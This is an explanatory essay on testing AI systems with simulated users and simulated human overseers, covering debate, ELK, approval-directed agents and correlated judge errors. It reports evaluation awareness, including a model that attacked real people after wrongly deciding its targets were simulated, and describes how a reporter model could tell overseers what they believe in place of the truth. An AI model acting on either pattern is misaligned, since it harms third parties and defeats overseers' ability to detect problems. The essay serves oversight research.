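Simulators were also poor at reporting on the experience. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the scale, although it was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was done. The benchmark's automatic check is also unreliable. People judged 70.6% of the conversations it failed to be successful, and a third of those it passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The number of failures a test detects therefore depends on who judges the conversations as well as on who plays the customer.

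In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on 18 of the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They picked three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks the agent never completed with a simulated user to tasks it always completed, so the simulated success rate is 50% by construction. The success rate with people in the United States was 45.2%, which looks like a good match.

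The match is much worse when tasks are grouped by how often they succeeded in simulation. People got the agent to succeed 30.8% of the time on tasks that always failed with simulated users, and 39% of the time on tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Luck may account for some of the gap on the hardest tasks, since a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, although each level had only three tasks.

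The average also hid differences between groups. White speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost exactly the simulated figure, while speakers of African American Vernacular English succeeded 39.4% of the time. Among people over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, respectively. A developer who relied on the simulation would have estimated the first group's success rate accurately but missed the second group's lower rate. Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulated users brought out different patterns of failure than real people did.

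The result also depended on which model played the customer. The same agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% across simulators. Neither team had people test several agents, so their studies can't show whether simulators would at least rank agents in the right order. The people in both studies were playing a part from written instructions, which may have made them more patient than customers with their own money at stake.

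### Users who hold on to a belief

A user who thinks his phone is tapped will probably not drop the idea because a chatbot challenges it, and he is even less likely to object when the chatbot agrees. A simulator has to reproduce both reactions. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested whether simulators do this, using real ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. The simulators received each conversation through the chatbot's reply and wrote the user's next message.

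Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of both. What made the difference for Luna was whether the chatbot was right:

| Chatbot's reply | Real users pushed back | Luna pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenged the user, wrongly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
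| Endorsed the user's view, which was correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed the user's view, which was wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

The last row matters most for safety. When the chatbot went along with a mistaken user, Luna usually objected, arguing against the belief it was supposed to hold. In one case, a real user repeated a mistaken theory about black holes after the chatbot agreed with it, while Luna, in the same position, explained what was wrong with the theory.

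This would ruin a test for flattery or shared delusion that runs over several turns, because the chatbot would seldom have a chance to make matters worse. If each turn were independent, a real user would let three mistaken endorsements pass without objecting 68% of the time, while Luna would do so only 7% of the time.

These percentages are approximate, because language models decided what counted as pushback and which positions were correct. Luna also often answered a challenge with "I meant ...", and about half of those messages insisted on the original position while appearing to clarify it. Counting them as insistence shrinks the gap in sensitivity between Luna and real users from 12 points to between 5 and 8.

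Not all simulators share the fault. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements, so it reacted to disagreement much as people do, but it pushed back about twice as often as they did. Huang also cites *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised models that found similar effects in participants and their simulated twins.

Showing Luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs, but it still didn't distinguish challenges from endorsements. Telling it to use only what the user had shown, and to react to whether the chatbot agreed, helped more. Luna then objected to 41% of mistaken endorsements, down from 57% on the same conversations, but this is still far from how people behave.

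### Simulated targets of persuasion

Developers test persuasion on simulated people partly because some of these tests would be unethical on real ones. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests on the same 15 models. In seven of the tests, the model has to persuade a person simulated by GPT-4.1-mini to, for example, eat less meat, believe a false claim or hand over money.

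The tests ranked the models' persuasiveness very differently. Seven models came first in at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave stable results, the average rank correlation between two tests was 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. Among the five most advanced models, the average was zero. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in two tests and last in another.

Much of this comes from refusals. Fable 5.1 scored zero in one game that involved tricking the target because it refused every round. Leaving out refused attempts raised the average correlation to 0.34, but this doesn't account for less obvious refusals. When asked to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its texts. In the texts where it argued as asked, it convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

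A low score can therefore mean that a model persuades badly, or that it persuades very well but usually refuses. The score that counts refusals shows what ordinary users will encounter, but a developer worried that somebody will get around the refusals needs the 91% figure.

It is much less clear how far either number applies to people. In two of the tests, Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced the target with a Claude model and got similar rankings, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. But two language models can share traits that people lack. For instance, a target model with information showing that a claim is false may resist it for reasons that an uninformed person doesn't have. Dementaviciute and colleagues report that earlier checks against human data found strong agreement for tests that score argument quality and mixed agreement for tests that measure changes in belief or behaviour.

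Better human data now exist for such checks. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) collected conversations in which 1,035 people asked for everyday advice from a chatbot with a hidden incentive, which could be harmful or benign. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' judgments of whether an argument changed someone's mind with labels those people verified. A developer could run a simulated target through these exchanges and see whether it is persuaded where the real people were.

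### Why rare users go missing

A simulator can match the human average and still almost never produce the people a safety test most needs. Suppose that a chatbot harms only extremely suggestible users, that suggestibility follows a bell curve, and that the harm begins 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. One person in 1,000 lies beyond that point. If the simulated users have the same mean but only 0.8 times the human standard deviation, the same point is 3.09 / 0.8 = 3.86 of their standard deviations above the mean, and only about one in 17,800 lies beyond it. The simulation would therefore underestimate the rate of harm by a factor of about 18.

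The error grows with the rarity of the harm:

| People harmed | Simulated users harmed | Harm understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 18 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 550 | 5.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 17,800 | 18 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 600,000 | 60 |

Checking the simulator on common problems would therefore reveal only a small error, and would give little information about its error on rare ones. The 0.8 is an assumption, but simulated people often vary less than real ones, as Peng and colleagues' digital twins did. Real traits also may not follow a bell curve, and a different distribution would change the factors.

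Panels of real testers can miss rare users too. A panel of 451 people, the size of Zhou and colleagues' study, has only a 36% chance of including anyone from the top 1 in 1,000. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 people. With 3,000 simulated users drawn from the narrower spread, the chance is only 15%. Simulated conversations are cheap, so a developer could run 53,000 of them to reach 95%, but this works only if the simulator's extreme users behave like extreme people.

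It is more efficient to have the simulator play extreme users more often than they occur in reality. For example, the developer can have it play a highly suggestible person in one conversation out of ten, which would make such people 100 times as common in the test as among real users. If only they are harmed, she can estimate how often harm will occur among real users by dividing the share of test conversations that end in harm by 100. She still has to learn from real data how common these people are. She also needs some evidence that the simulator plays them accurately, and such evidence is scarce for people who are hard to recruit.

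### When the tested model notices

A test is also less useful if the model under test behaves differently because it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation. This figure covers the evaluation as a whole and doesn't measure how often the model recognised a simulated user. The model may also have considered the possibility without acting on it.

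Simulated users could still be one of the clues that a model is being tested. If a simple classifier can tell simulated searchers from real ones, as in *AutoSim*, a leading model probably can too, at least when the simulated user is unusually polite and writes in full paragraphs.

It is harder to establish how much suspicion changes behaviour. In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, a judge model could connect internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. The blogger cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

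A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, so the simulation understates the harm, or it may decide that nothing is at stake and behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed.

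Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that uses this excuse may also use it with real people. Good behaviour should count for less when the reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer could estimate how much the simulation changes the model's behaviour by giving it two versions of the same conversation, one with messages from a consenting real user and one with the simulator's, and comparing what it does in each.

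### Finding failures for people to confirm

Simulated users are much better at finding a chatbot's failures than at showing that it has none. If the chatbot encourages a delusion in a simulated conversation, the developer knows that it can do this, even though the user was not real. She learns much less from a thousand simulated conversations that go well, because the simulated users may have been too polite, too well informed or too ordinary to cause trouble.

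Simulated people can also find things that real people miss. *Bridging HCI and AI Research for the Evaluation of Conversational SE Assistants* (2025) describes earlier work in which a language model played a person using an interface. The model helped identify unusual cases and gave substantial usability feedback that human users hadn't given. A simulator can try the same conversation with a hundred small variations, repeat it after every change to the chatbot, and play people whom it would be wrong to put at risk.

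People then have to review what the simulator found. For each suspected failure, they can judge whether a real user could plausibly have written those messages and whether the reply would have done harm. Someone who has worked with vulnerable people will judge this better than a crowdworker. Where it is safe, testers can also try to reproduce the failure in their own words. If they can't, the failure may depend on a quirk of the simulator's writing, and is less urgent.

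Reviewing only the failures that simulation found leaves out those it missed, so claims about the chatbot's overall performance need a separate check. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks that covers every domain. If the results with people rank the agents differently, the developer shouldn't rely on the simulated ranking.

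## Can a simulated overseer judge the work of a stronger AI?

Suppose an AI system rewrites ten thousand lines of a hospital's scheduling software overnight, and an engineer has to approve the change in the morning. She can't check every line, and she may not understand parts of the new code. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to help people like her supervise systems with more expertise than they have.

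A model of the engineer could serve as a test subject in that research. It would judge many trial cases so that researchers could learn which kind of help leads real engineers to the right decision. For this use, the model only has to predict what she would do, including her mistakes. The hospital could also let the model approve the change in her place. But approval puts the code into use, so the hospital would also need to know whether the code is safe and who decided to run it.

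### Debate with human and model judges

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to help overseers judge stronger AI systems. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either system picks an answer. The researchers hoped that the judge would spot a false claim more easily when a capable opponent pointed out its flaws.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about science-fiction stories several thousand words long. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of a language model that had the full story argued over three rounds, one for each answer, and then a judge without access to the story chose an answer. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the quotes that matched it exactly. For comparison, other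 judges heard from a single model, called a consultant, that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

| Help given to the judge | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Compared with no help, debate improved the scores of both human and model judges by 28 points. A consultant improved people's scores by 18 points but models' by only 6. An experiment with only model judges would therefore have overestimated debate's lead over consultancy for people, putting it at 22 points instead of 10.

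The human results probably overstate how well ordinary reviewers would do. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges, kept the 21 who did best in a trial, and gave them five weeks of practice. The model judges are long out of date, but a newer model wouldn't necessarily be a better stand-in. The stories come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, so a current model may have been trained on them and would then have information the judge isn't supposed to have.

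Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, mainly by having them write several arguments and keep the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate, because the change helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. When consultants became more persuasive, judges became less accurate. The debate result is one of the most hopeful about the method, since it suggests that debate could improve as AI systems do. But the team measured the trend with model judges, so whether it holds for people depends on whether those models were good stand-ins.

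*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) based its debates on a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues but compared many more models. More capable judges were harder to persuade of a wrong answer, but more capable debaters were no better at persuading them. Khan and colleagues likewise found that stronger judges were more accurate against debaters of every strength. If the judge's ability matters this much, a stand-in has to be about as capable as the people it represents, not just weaker than the debaters.

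### Whether model judges make human mistakes

The models' 54% accuracy could mean that they believed every consultant or that they guessed, since a judge who did either would be right half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) points towards the first explanation. It used GPT-4o and a small Qwen model to judge claims about Covid and the climate. Both became more accurate when a consultant argued for the truth and much less accurate when a consultant argued confidently against it. Debate made their accuracy steadier, especially for the weaker model, although the order of the speakers still affected the result.

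People in the study by Khan and colleagues also did badly when the consultant was wrong, though the models seem to make this mistake more often. Khan and colleagues also found that the order and length of the arguments biased their model judges, so they showed each debate to a model judge twice, with the debaters swapped, and limited the number of words. That makes sense when the aim is an accurate verdict, but a stand-in for people should keep whatever order effects people have.

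*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared how people and models rated debate speeches. Some models agreed with the human raters as well as the raters agreed with each other, and one Qwen model agreed with them even more closely. But strong models tended to give lower scores than people did. A model with this bias might rank the speeches correctly and still underestimate how many listeners a weak speech would persuade.

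The audit *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared how closely models agreed with human raters with how closely the raters agreed with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On one dataset, the best model scored 0.753 and the raters scored 0.920. On another, the model scored 0.620, higher than the raters' 0.562, which suggests that it follows the majority instead of imitating individual raters.

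Similar accuracy doesn't imply similar mistakes either. At the rates Khan and colleagues report, people misjudge 12 debates in 100 and models misjudge 24. If the two sets of mistakes were unrelated, the models would misjudge only about 3 of the 12 debates that misled people. A researcher who used those models to find arguments that fool people would miss about 9 and collect about 21 that fool only the models.

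### Predicting when people are misled

For each debate transcript, a cognitive model of the judge would estimate how likely a person is to pick the wrong answer. Researchers could then search thousands of transcripts for the ones most likely to mislead people and show those to real judges.

Simulated overseers could save a lot of human work, because oversight experiments need many judgments. Suppose one form of debate misleads people 12% of the time and an improved form misleads them 8% of the time. Researchers would need about 880 judgments of each form to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The final test by Khan and colleagues produced 953 judgments across all their methods, and the whole study took more than a thousand hours of the judges' time.

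Khan and colleagues' analysis of people's mistakes suggests how to check such a model. In debates, people mostly went wrong because the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotes. When a consultant was wrong, people mostly failed to draw out the quotes that would have exposed the error. Researchers could replace a good quote with a poor one, show both versions to people, and see whether the model's predictions shift as much as people's verdicts. They could also check whether the model reproduces a surprising finding from the study, that letting judges question the debaters didn't improve the judges' accuracy.

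A good model would probably need to account for the judge's existing beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* examined their influence by comparing judges with mainstream and sceptical beliefs about Covid. Data are also scarce. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgments, while Centaur was trained on more than ten million choices, none of them about debates. Overoptimisation could also recur, because debaters trained to win against the predicted judge could learn to exploit the prediction's errors.

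### Acting on predicted approval

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, proposed that an AI system should choose each action by predicting how highly its operator would rate it. His essay *Approval directed agents* starts from the common worry that if powerful systems pursue goals of their own, those goals may shape the future as much as ours do. *Abstract approval-direction* defines the quantity to maximise, V(a), as the extent to which the operator would consider action *a* to be good "upon reflection".

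If an assistant's goal is to keep the hospital's waiting lists short, and nobody told it that cancelled referrals don't count, it has a reason to cancel referrals and to hide this from the engineer, who would stop it. An approval-directed assistant would predict that she would object to both the cancellations and the concealment, so it would do neither. Christiano expected this approach to keep most of the benefits of pursuing goals while being easier to define and more tolerant of errors. The assistant can't ask the engineer about every step, so it needs a model that predicts her ratings.

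But her ratings are only as good as her understanding, and the assistant may propose things she can't follow. Christiano proposed letting her consult simulated copies of herself. She divides a hard question into easier ones and gives each to a copy, who can divide it again and consult further copies. He called this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". The final answer could then draw on far more work than one person could do, while every step stays small enough for a person to judge.

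Small errors add up in such a tree. If each copy passes on three questions and the tree is four levels deep below the engineer, it has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 members. If each member has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake that spoils the final answer, the chance that none does is 0.99¹²¹, or about 30%. Copies could catch many slips by checking each other's work, but they are much less likely to catch a mistake that comes from something the engineer doesn't know, because they all lack the same knowledge. It is also unclear whether every hard question divides into easy ones. For example, seeing that a long design is unsafe may require holding most of it in mind at once.

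### The human simulator as an aligned AI

Biddulph (2026), in *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI*, goes further and makes the simulated person the whole system. Language models are hard to align partly because they may think very differently from people. A system that did what a particular human would do, as closely as possible, would avoid this difficulty and be, in some sense, trivially aligned to that human. Biddulph thinks it might not be hard to build, because a pretrained language model already roughly simulates people and would need only a little more training to simulate one person robustly. He expects such a system to be capable enough to transform society for the better, though it might not be the most capable AI possible.

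He assumes that the simulator faithfully reproduces any person doing any mental task, runs faster and more cheaply than a person, and can run as many copies at once. He also assumes a world in which the most capable AI systems are all human simulators. He concedes that even then, powerful simulators could be very harmful and destabilising, and society would have to discuss carefully how to deploy them.

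One source of harm is that people aren't reliably safe. *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* argues that human-like AI in general would understand human ethics at least as well as people do, but couldn't be counted on to act ethically under pressure. The essay offers some reassurance, since a system with roughly human abilities would be open to human forms of control, such as police investigation. That reassurance is weaker under Biddulph's assumptions, because an investigator would have trouble keeping up with a thousand fast copies of a dishonest accountant.

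The evidence also falls far short of showing that simulations are faithful to the people they model. Even simulations based on two-hour interviews poorly predicted how people play economic games. A simulated overseer would have to predict how one particular engineer responds to code nobody has seen before.

For oversight of a stronger AI, the assumption about the rest of the world matters most. If the system under review isn't a human simulator and knows more than any human, the simulated overseer can apply a lot of human understanding, but nothing beyond it. A hundred copies of the engineer could quickly read all ten thousand lines, which would help catch errors she would miss for lack of time, but not errors she wouldn't recognise even after a month.

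In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that an AI system with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. If he is right, a developer would do better to test what an overseeing model does in dangerous situations than to make it resemble a person.

### Work that people can't evaluate

A cognitive model learns from people's behavior, and people can approve work they don't understand. Suppose 90% of engineers would approve a sound version of some new software, and 90% would also approve a version with a subtle flaw, because they can't tell the two apart. A perfect model of these engineers would accurately predict 90% approval for both versions, so its predictions wouldn't help anyone detect the flaw.

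Approval is sometimes weak evidence of safety, even when people could have spotted the danger. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests, and its paid testers approved about 86% of dangerous requests. If ordinary requests are nearly all safe and the two groups behave alike, one approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by 0.97/0.86, or about 1.1. A stand-in that approved requests at the same rates would provide no better evidence.

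Researchers can collect some of the missing data by creating the gap in knowledge artificially, as Khan and colleagues did when they withheld the stories from the judges. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could see when judges went wrong. But Khan and colleagues note that their result depended on verified quotes. Without them, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is true. They also note that the stronger side in their experiment only had more information, while future systems may also reason better than their judges. A model fitted to such judgments would have to predict how people judge a system that reasons better than they do, and its training data would contain no examples of that. The gambling studies showed that predictions can transfer badly even between two groups of people facing similar problems.

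### The diamond in the vault

A 2021 report from Christiano's research group describes a related problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It decides which doors to lock and which traps to spring by predicting what will happen in the vault and what the camera will show. Its owners want to know whether the diamond is safe, so they train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state.

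To train the reporter, people watch the predicted video and write down the answers they believe. The reporter could learn to translate what the predictor knows about the vault into plain language, which makes it a "direct translator". Or it could learn to work out what a person would conclude from the video, which makes it a "human simulator". The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions, contrasts the two in cases like the first and last of these:

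| In the vault | On the camera | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, camera tampered with | Diamond | Yes | No |

In the last case, the predictor predicted the theft, but an owner who asks the human simulator gets the answer that nothing is wrong.

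Training may favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people label 10,000 videos, and in 10 of them a thief has fooled the camera and therefore the people. The direct translator contradicts those 10 labels, so it scores worse than the human simulator, which contradicts none. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a plain-language introduction, explains why it isn't enough to leave out every case in which people are mistaken. When all the labels are right, telling the truth and telling people what they believe earn the same score, so training doesn't favour telling the truth.

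One proposed fix was for the owners to reward reporters for answers that vary more, because a direct translator's answers depend on more than the video. A human simulator that said "yes" to every clear picture of a diamond should then lose to the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample. A careful person who saw such a picture might still allow a 1% chance of a trick, so the simulator can answer "no" in 1% of these cases and use irrelevant details of the predictor's state to choose which ones. Its answers then vary as required, but they are unrelated to whether a thief has been in the vault.

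The problem is still unsolved in general. Friedl and colleagues (2026) formalized it mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which show how facts about the world, a system's choices and its rewards affect one another.

A cognitive model used as an overseer is deliberately built to be a human simulator, which in the ELK report arises by accident during training. A perfect model of the owner would answer "yes" when asked about the doctored video, because she would, and improving the model's negative log-likelihood would not change that answer.

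Unlike the model, the real owner can also go down to the vault and look if something about the picture bothers her. A good cognitive model would predict that she goes, but it couldn't predict what she finds unless it had another source of information about the diamond. Much of the value of human oversight comes from checks like this, such as running the code on a spare machine or phoning the ward that will use it.

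### What the law requires of natural persons

A secretary who correctly predicts that her manager will sign a contract hasn't signed it. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments made up to July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that "natural persons" (human beings) can effectively oversee them while they are in use.

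The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on that output, to disregard or reverse it, and to stop the system safely. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so a model of a competent person doesn't qualify, however accurate it is.

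For most high-risk systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output. A company could therefore use a simulated overseer as an extra check, as long as suitable people can still monitor the system and step in. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

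None of this applies yet. An annotated edition of *Article 14* gives the starting date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) attributes the delay to an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026.

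Much of the oversight discussed here also falls outside Article 14. A general coding assistant isn't high-risk just because it can delete files. Article 2(8) of the Act, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. Researchers can therefore use simulated judges in debate experiments without breaching Article 14.

A legal duty to appoint a human overseer doesn't make her good at the job, and she may be as inattentive as Claude Code's testers. But she can explain her decision if asked, and can refuse for a reason nobody foresaw. A company that wants accuracy and accountability can have an automated classifier block what it recognises and leave the remaining decisions to her.

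### Longer reflection

Christiano's phrase "upon reflection" offers a reply to some of these objections. The model could predict what the engineer would conclude after a month of study, with expert advice and every tool she asked for, rather than what she would click at the end of a long day. This would remove many of the mistakes caused by haste.

Developers could collect data for the early part of that curve by recording engineers' verdicts after ten minutes, an hour and a week, and then train a model to predict how the verdicts change. If 30% of engineers find a certain kind of flaw in ten minutes and 70% find it in a week, the model might reasonably predict that more would find it in a month. But if nobody finds a flaw within a week, the data can't show whether engineers would find it in a month or never.

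Reflection doesn't solve the vault problem either. If the camera shows a flawless picture of the diamond, the simulated owner could study it for a year without discovering the theft. Letting her investigate would help, but someone has to supply the results. If the stronger AI supplies them, she is relying on the system she is supposed to check.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

A more practical response is to let the stand-in judge the cases it is sure about and pass the rest to a person. Results from the human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues suggest how well this could work. The judges stated their confidence in each verdict. When the team dropped verdicts with a confidence below 75%, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

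If the judges were right on 88% of all questions, they made 12 mistakes per 100, about 4 among the 65 confident verdicts and 8 among the 35 uncertain ones. People who had read the story are right at least 89% of the time, so they would make about 4 mistakes on the 35 uncertain questions. Passing those questions to them would raise overall accuracy to roughly 92%. About a third of the original mistakes would remain, because the judges were confident in those verdicts and would not have passed them on.

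Passing the uncertain cases to a stronger model instead of a person may do little to prevent confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by Jev Choice, a cheap decision model used as a judge. Three language models then judged the same items, and 96% of their 252 verdicts repeated Jev Choice's wrong answer.

A cognitive model's uncertainty also differs from that of a judge who is trying to be right. It reflects how much people would disagree about a case, and people may all agree about a dangerous one. Everyone who saw the doctored video would say that the diamond was there, so the model would predict approval with near certainty and never send the case to a person.

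Even if the stand-in's predictions are well calibrated, any threshold short of certainty will let through some commands that people would have refused. If the stand-in approves 10,000 commands, each with a predicted 97% chance of human approval, the user would have refused about 300 of them. Those 300 may include the commands that permission requests are meant to stop.

Developers can make escalation safer by basing it on more than the stand-in's confidence. A person could decide every case in which a mistake would be hard to undo, such as deleting patient records, however confidently the stand-in predicts that she would approve. Experts could also investigate a random sample of the approvals in depth, as long as the sample is large enough to include rare harms. These investigations can catch only harm that the experts are able to recognise, so they need evidence that doesn't come from the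 system under review, such as what they see when they open the vault themselves.

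## Is it circular to check AI with an AI model of people?

A simulated rater or overseer is usually a language model, and so is the system it checks. A sceptic could call this circular, because whatever causes errors in one model may also cause errors in the other. This objection combines several problems that have different remedies. The simulator may have been trained on the experiments that developers use to test it, or it may make the same mistakes as the system under review. Some of the "human" data used to build it may come from chatbots. Developers may also validate it against another simulator, or keep using it after people have changed.

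### Experiments the simulator has already read

Language models train on published psychology papers, so a model can reproduce a famous result from memory without being able to predict how people behave. This is probably why Peng and colleagues' digital twins stuck with the default option in a published experiment but not in a new one. Questionnaires have the same weakness. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could reproduce the questions, apply the scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

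Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, tested whether recognising an experiment helps a model predict its results. They gave 50 language models 258 experiments from 100 papers, mostly on everyday reasoning about people and objects. In a separate test, they showed models the materials of published experiments and asked for the paper's title. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the exact title in 29 of 175 cases (16.6%) and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2.9%, while open models almost never did. Gemini's recall of the title had a correlation of only 0.11 with how well it predicted the responses, which could easily be chance.

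That test can't rule out contamination, since a model may have memorised a result without its title, and a true correlation of 0.25 would also be compatible with the data. The models' mediocre scores are better evidence against contamination. On text experiments, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average responses, compared with a human benchmark of 93%. A model that had memorised the results would have done much better. The low scores weren't due to the old data either. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new averages accounted for 84% of the variation in the original ones, and Gemini's predictions accounted for 62%.

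*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who collect ratings of words, lists several precautions against testing a model on items it saw in training. If the training data are public, researchers can search them for the test items. They can also use data published after the model's training ended, although they often can't verify the company's stated date. Or they can write new items and have people judge them. New items are the surest precaution, and they are easy to get when a simulator rates a chatbot's answers, because the simulator can't have read answers written after its training ended.

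### Two checks that miss the same faults

Suppose that a simulated reviewer and a judge model both check a company's code, and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, only 1% of faults get past both. If the two models tend to miss the same faults, the share is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second check then catches 45% of the faults that the first one missed, instead of 90%.

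Correlations of this size are realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. A developer who buys the overseer from a competitor therefore gains less independence than one might expect.

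Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern among judge models that had to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation was 0.21 among ten much less accurate judges made from five small open models.

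A standard formula converts such a correlation into the number of independent judges that a panel of n judges is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The ten small judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and the three leading judges are worth 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine had a correlation of 0.39 and were worth 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

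Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so the judges' errors were failures to predict what most people say. A simulated rater would need to avoid those errors. Human raters' errors were also correlated, but less strongly, and the human raters scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure.

The table applies the measured correlations to two checks that each miss 10% of faults.

| Correlation between errors | Faults that both miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
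|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.21 (ten small open judges) | 2.9% | 71% |
| 0.39 (nine judges from seven families) | 4.5% | 55% |
| 0.56 (GPT, Claude and Grok) | 6.0% | 40% |

Using a different kind of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that decision models from two vendors shared errors with language model judges. Mixing strong and weak models helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open judges to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% on their own. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a panel cannot by itself expose an error that all its members endorse.

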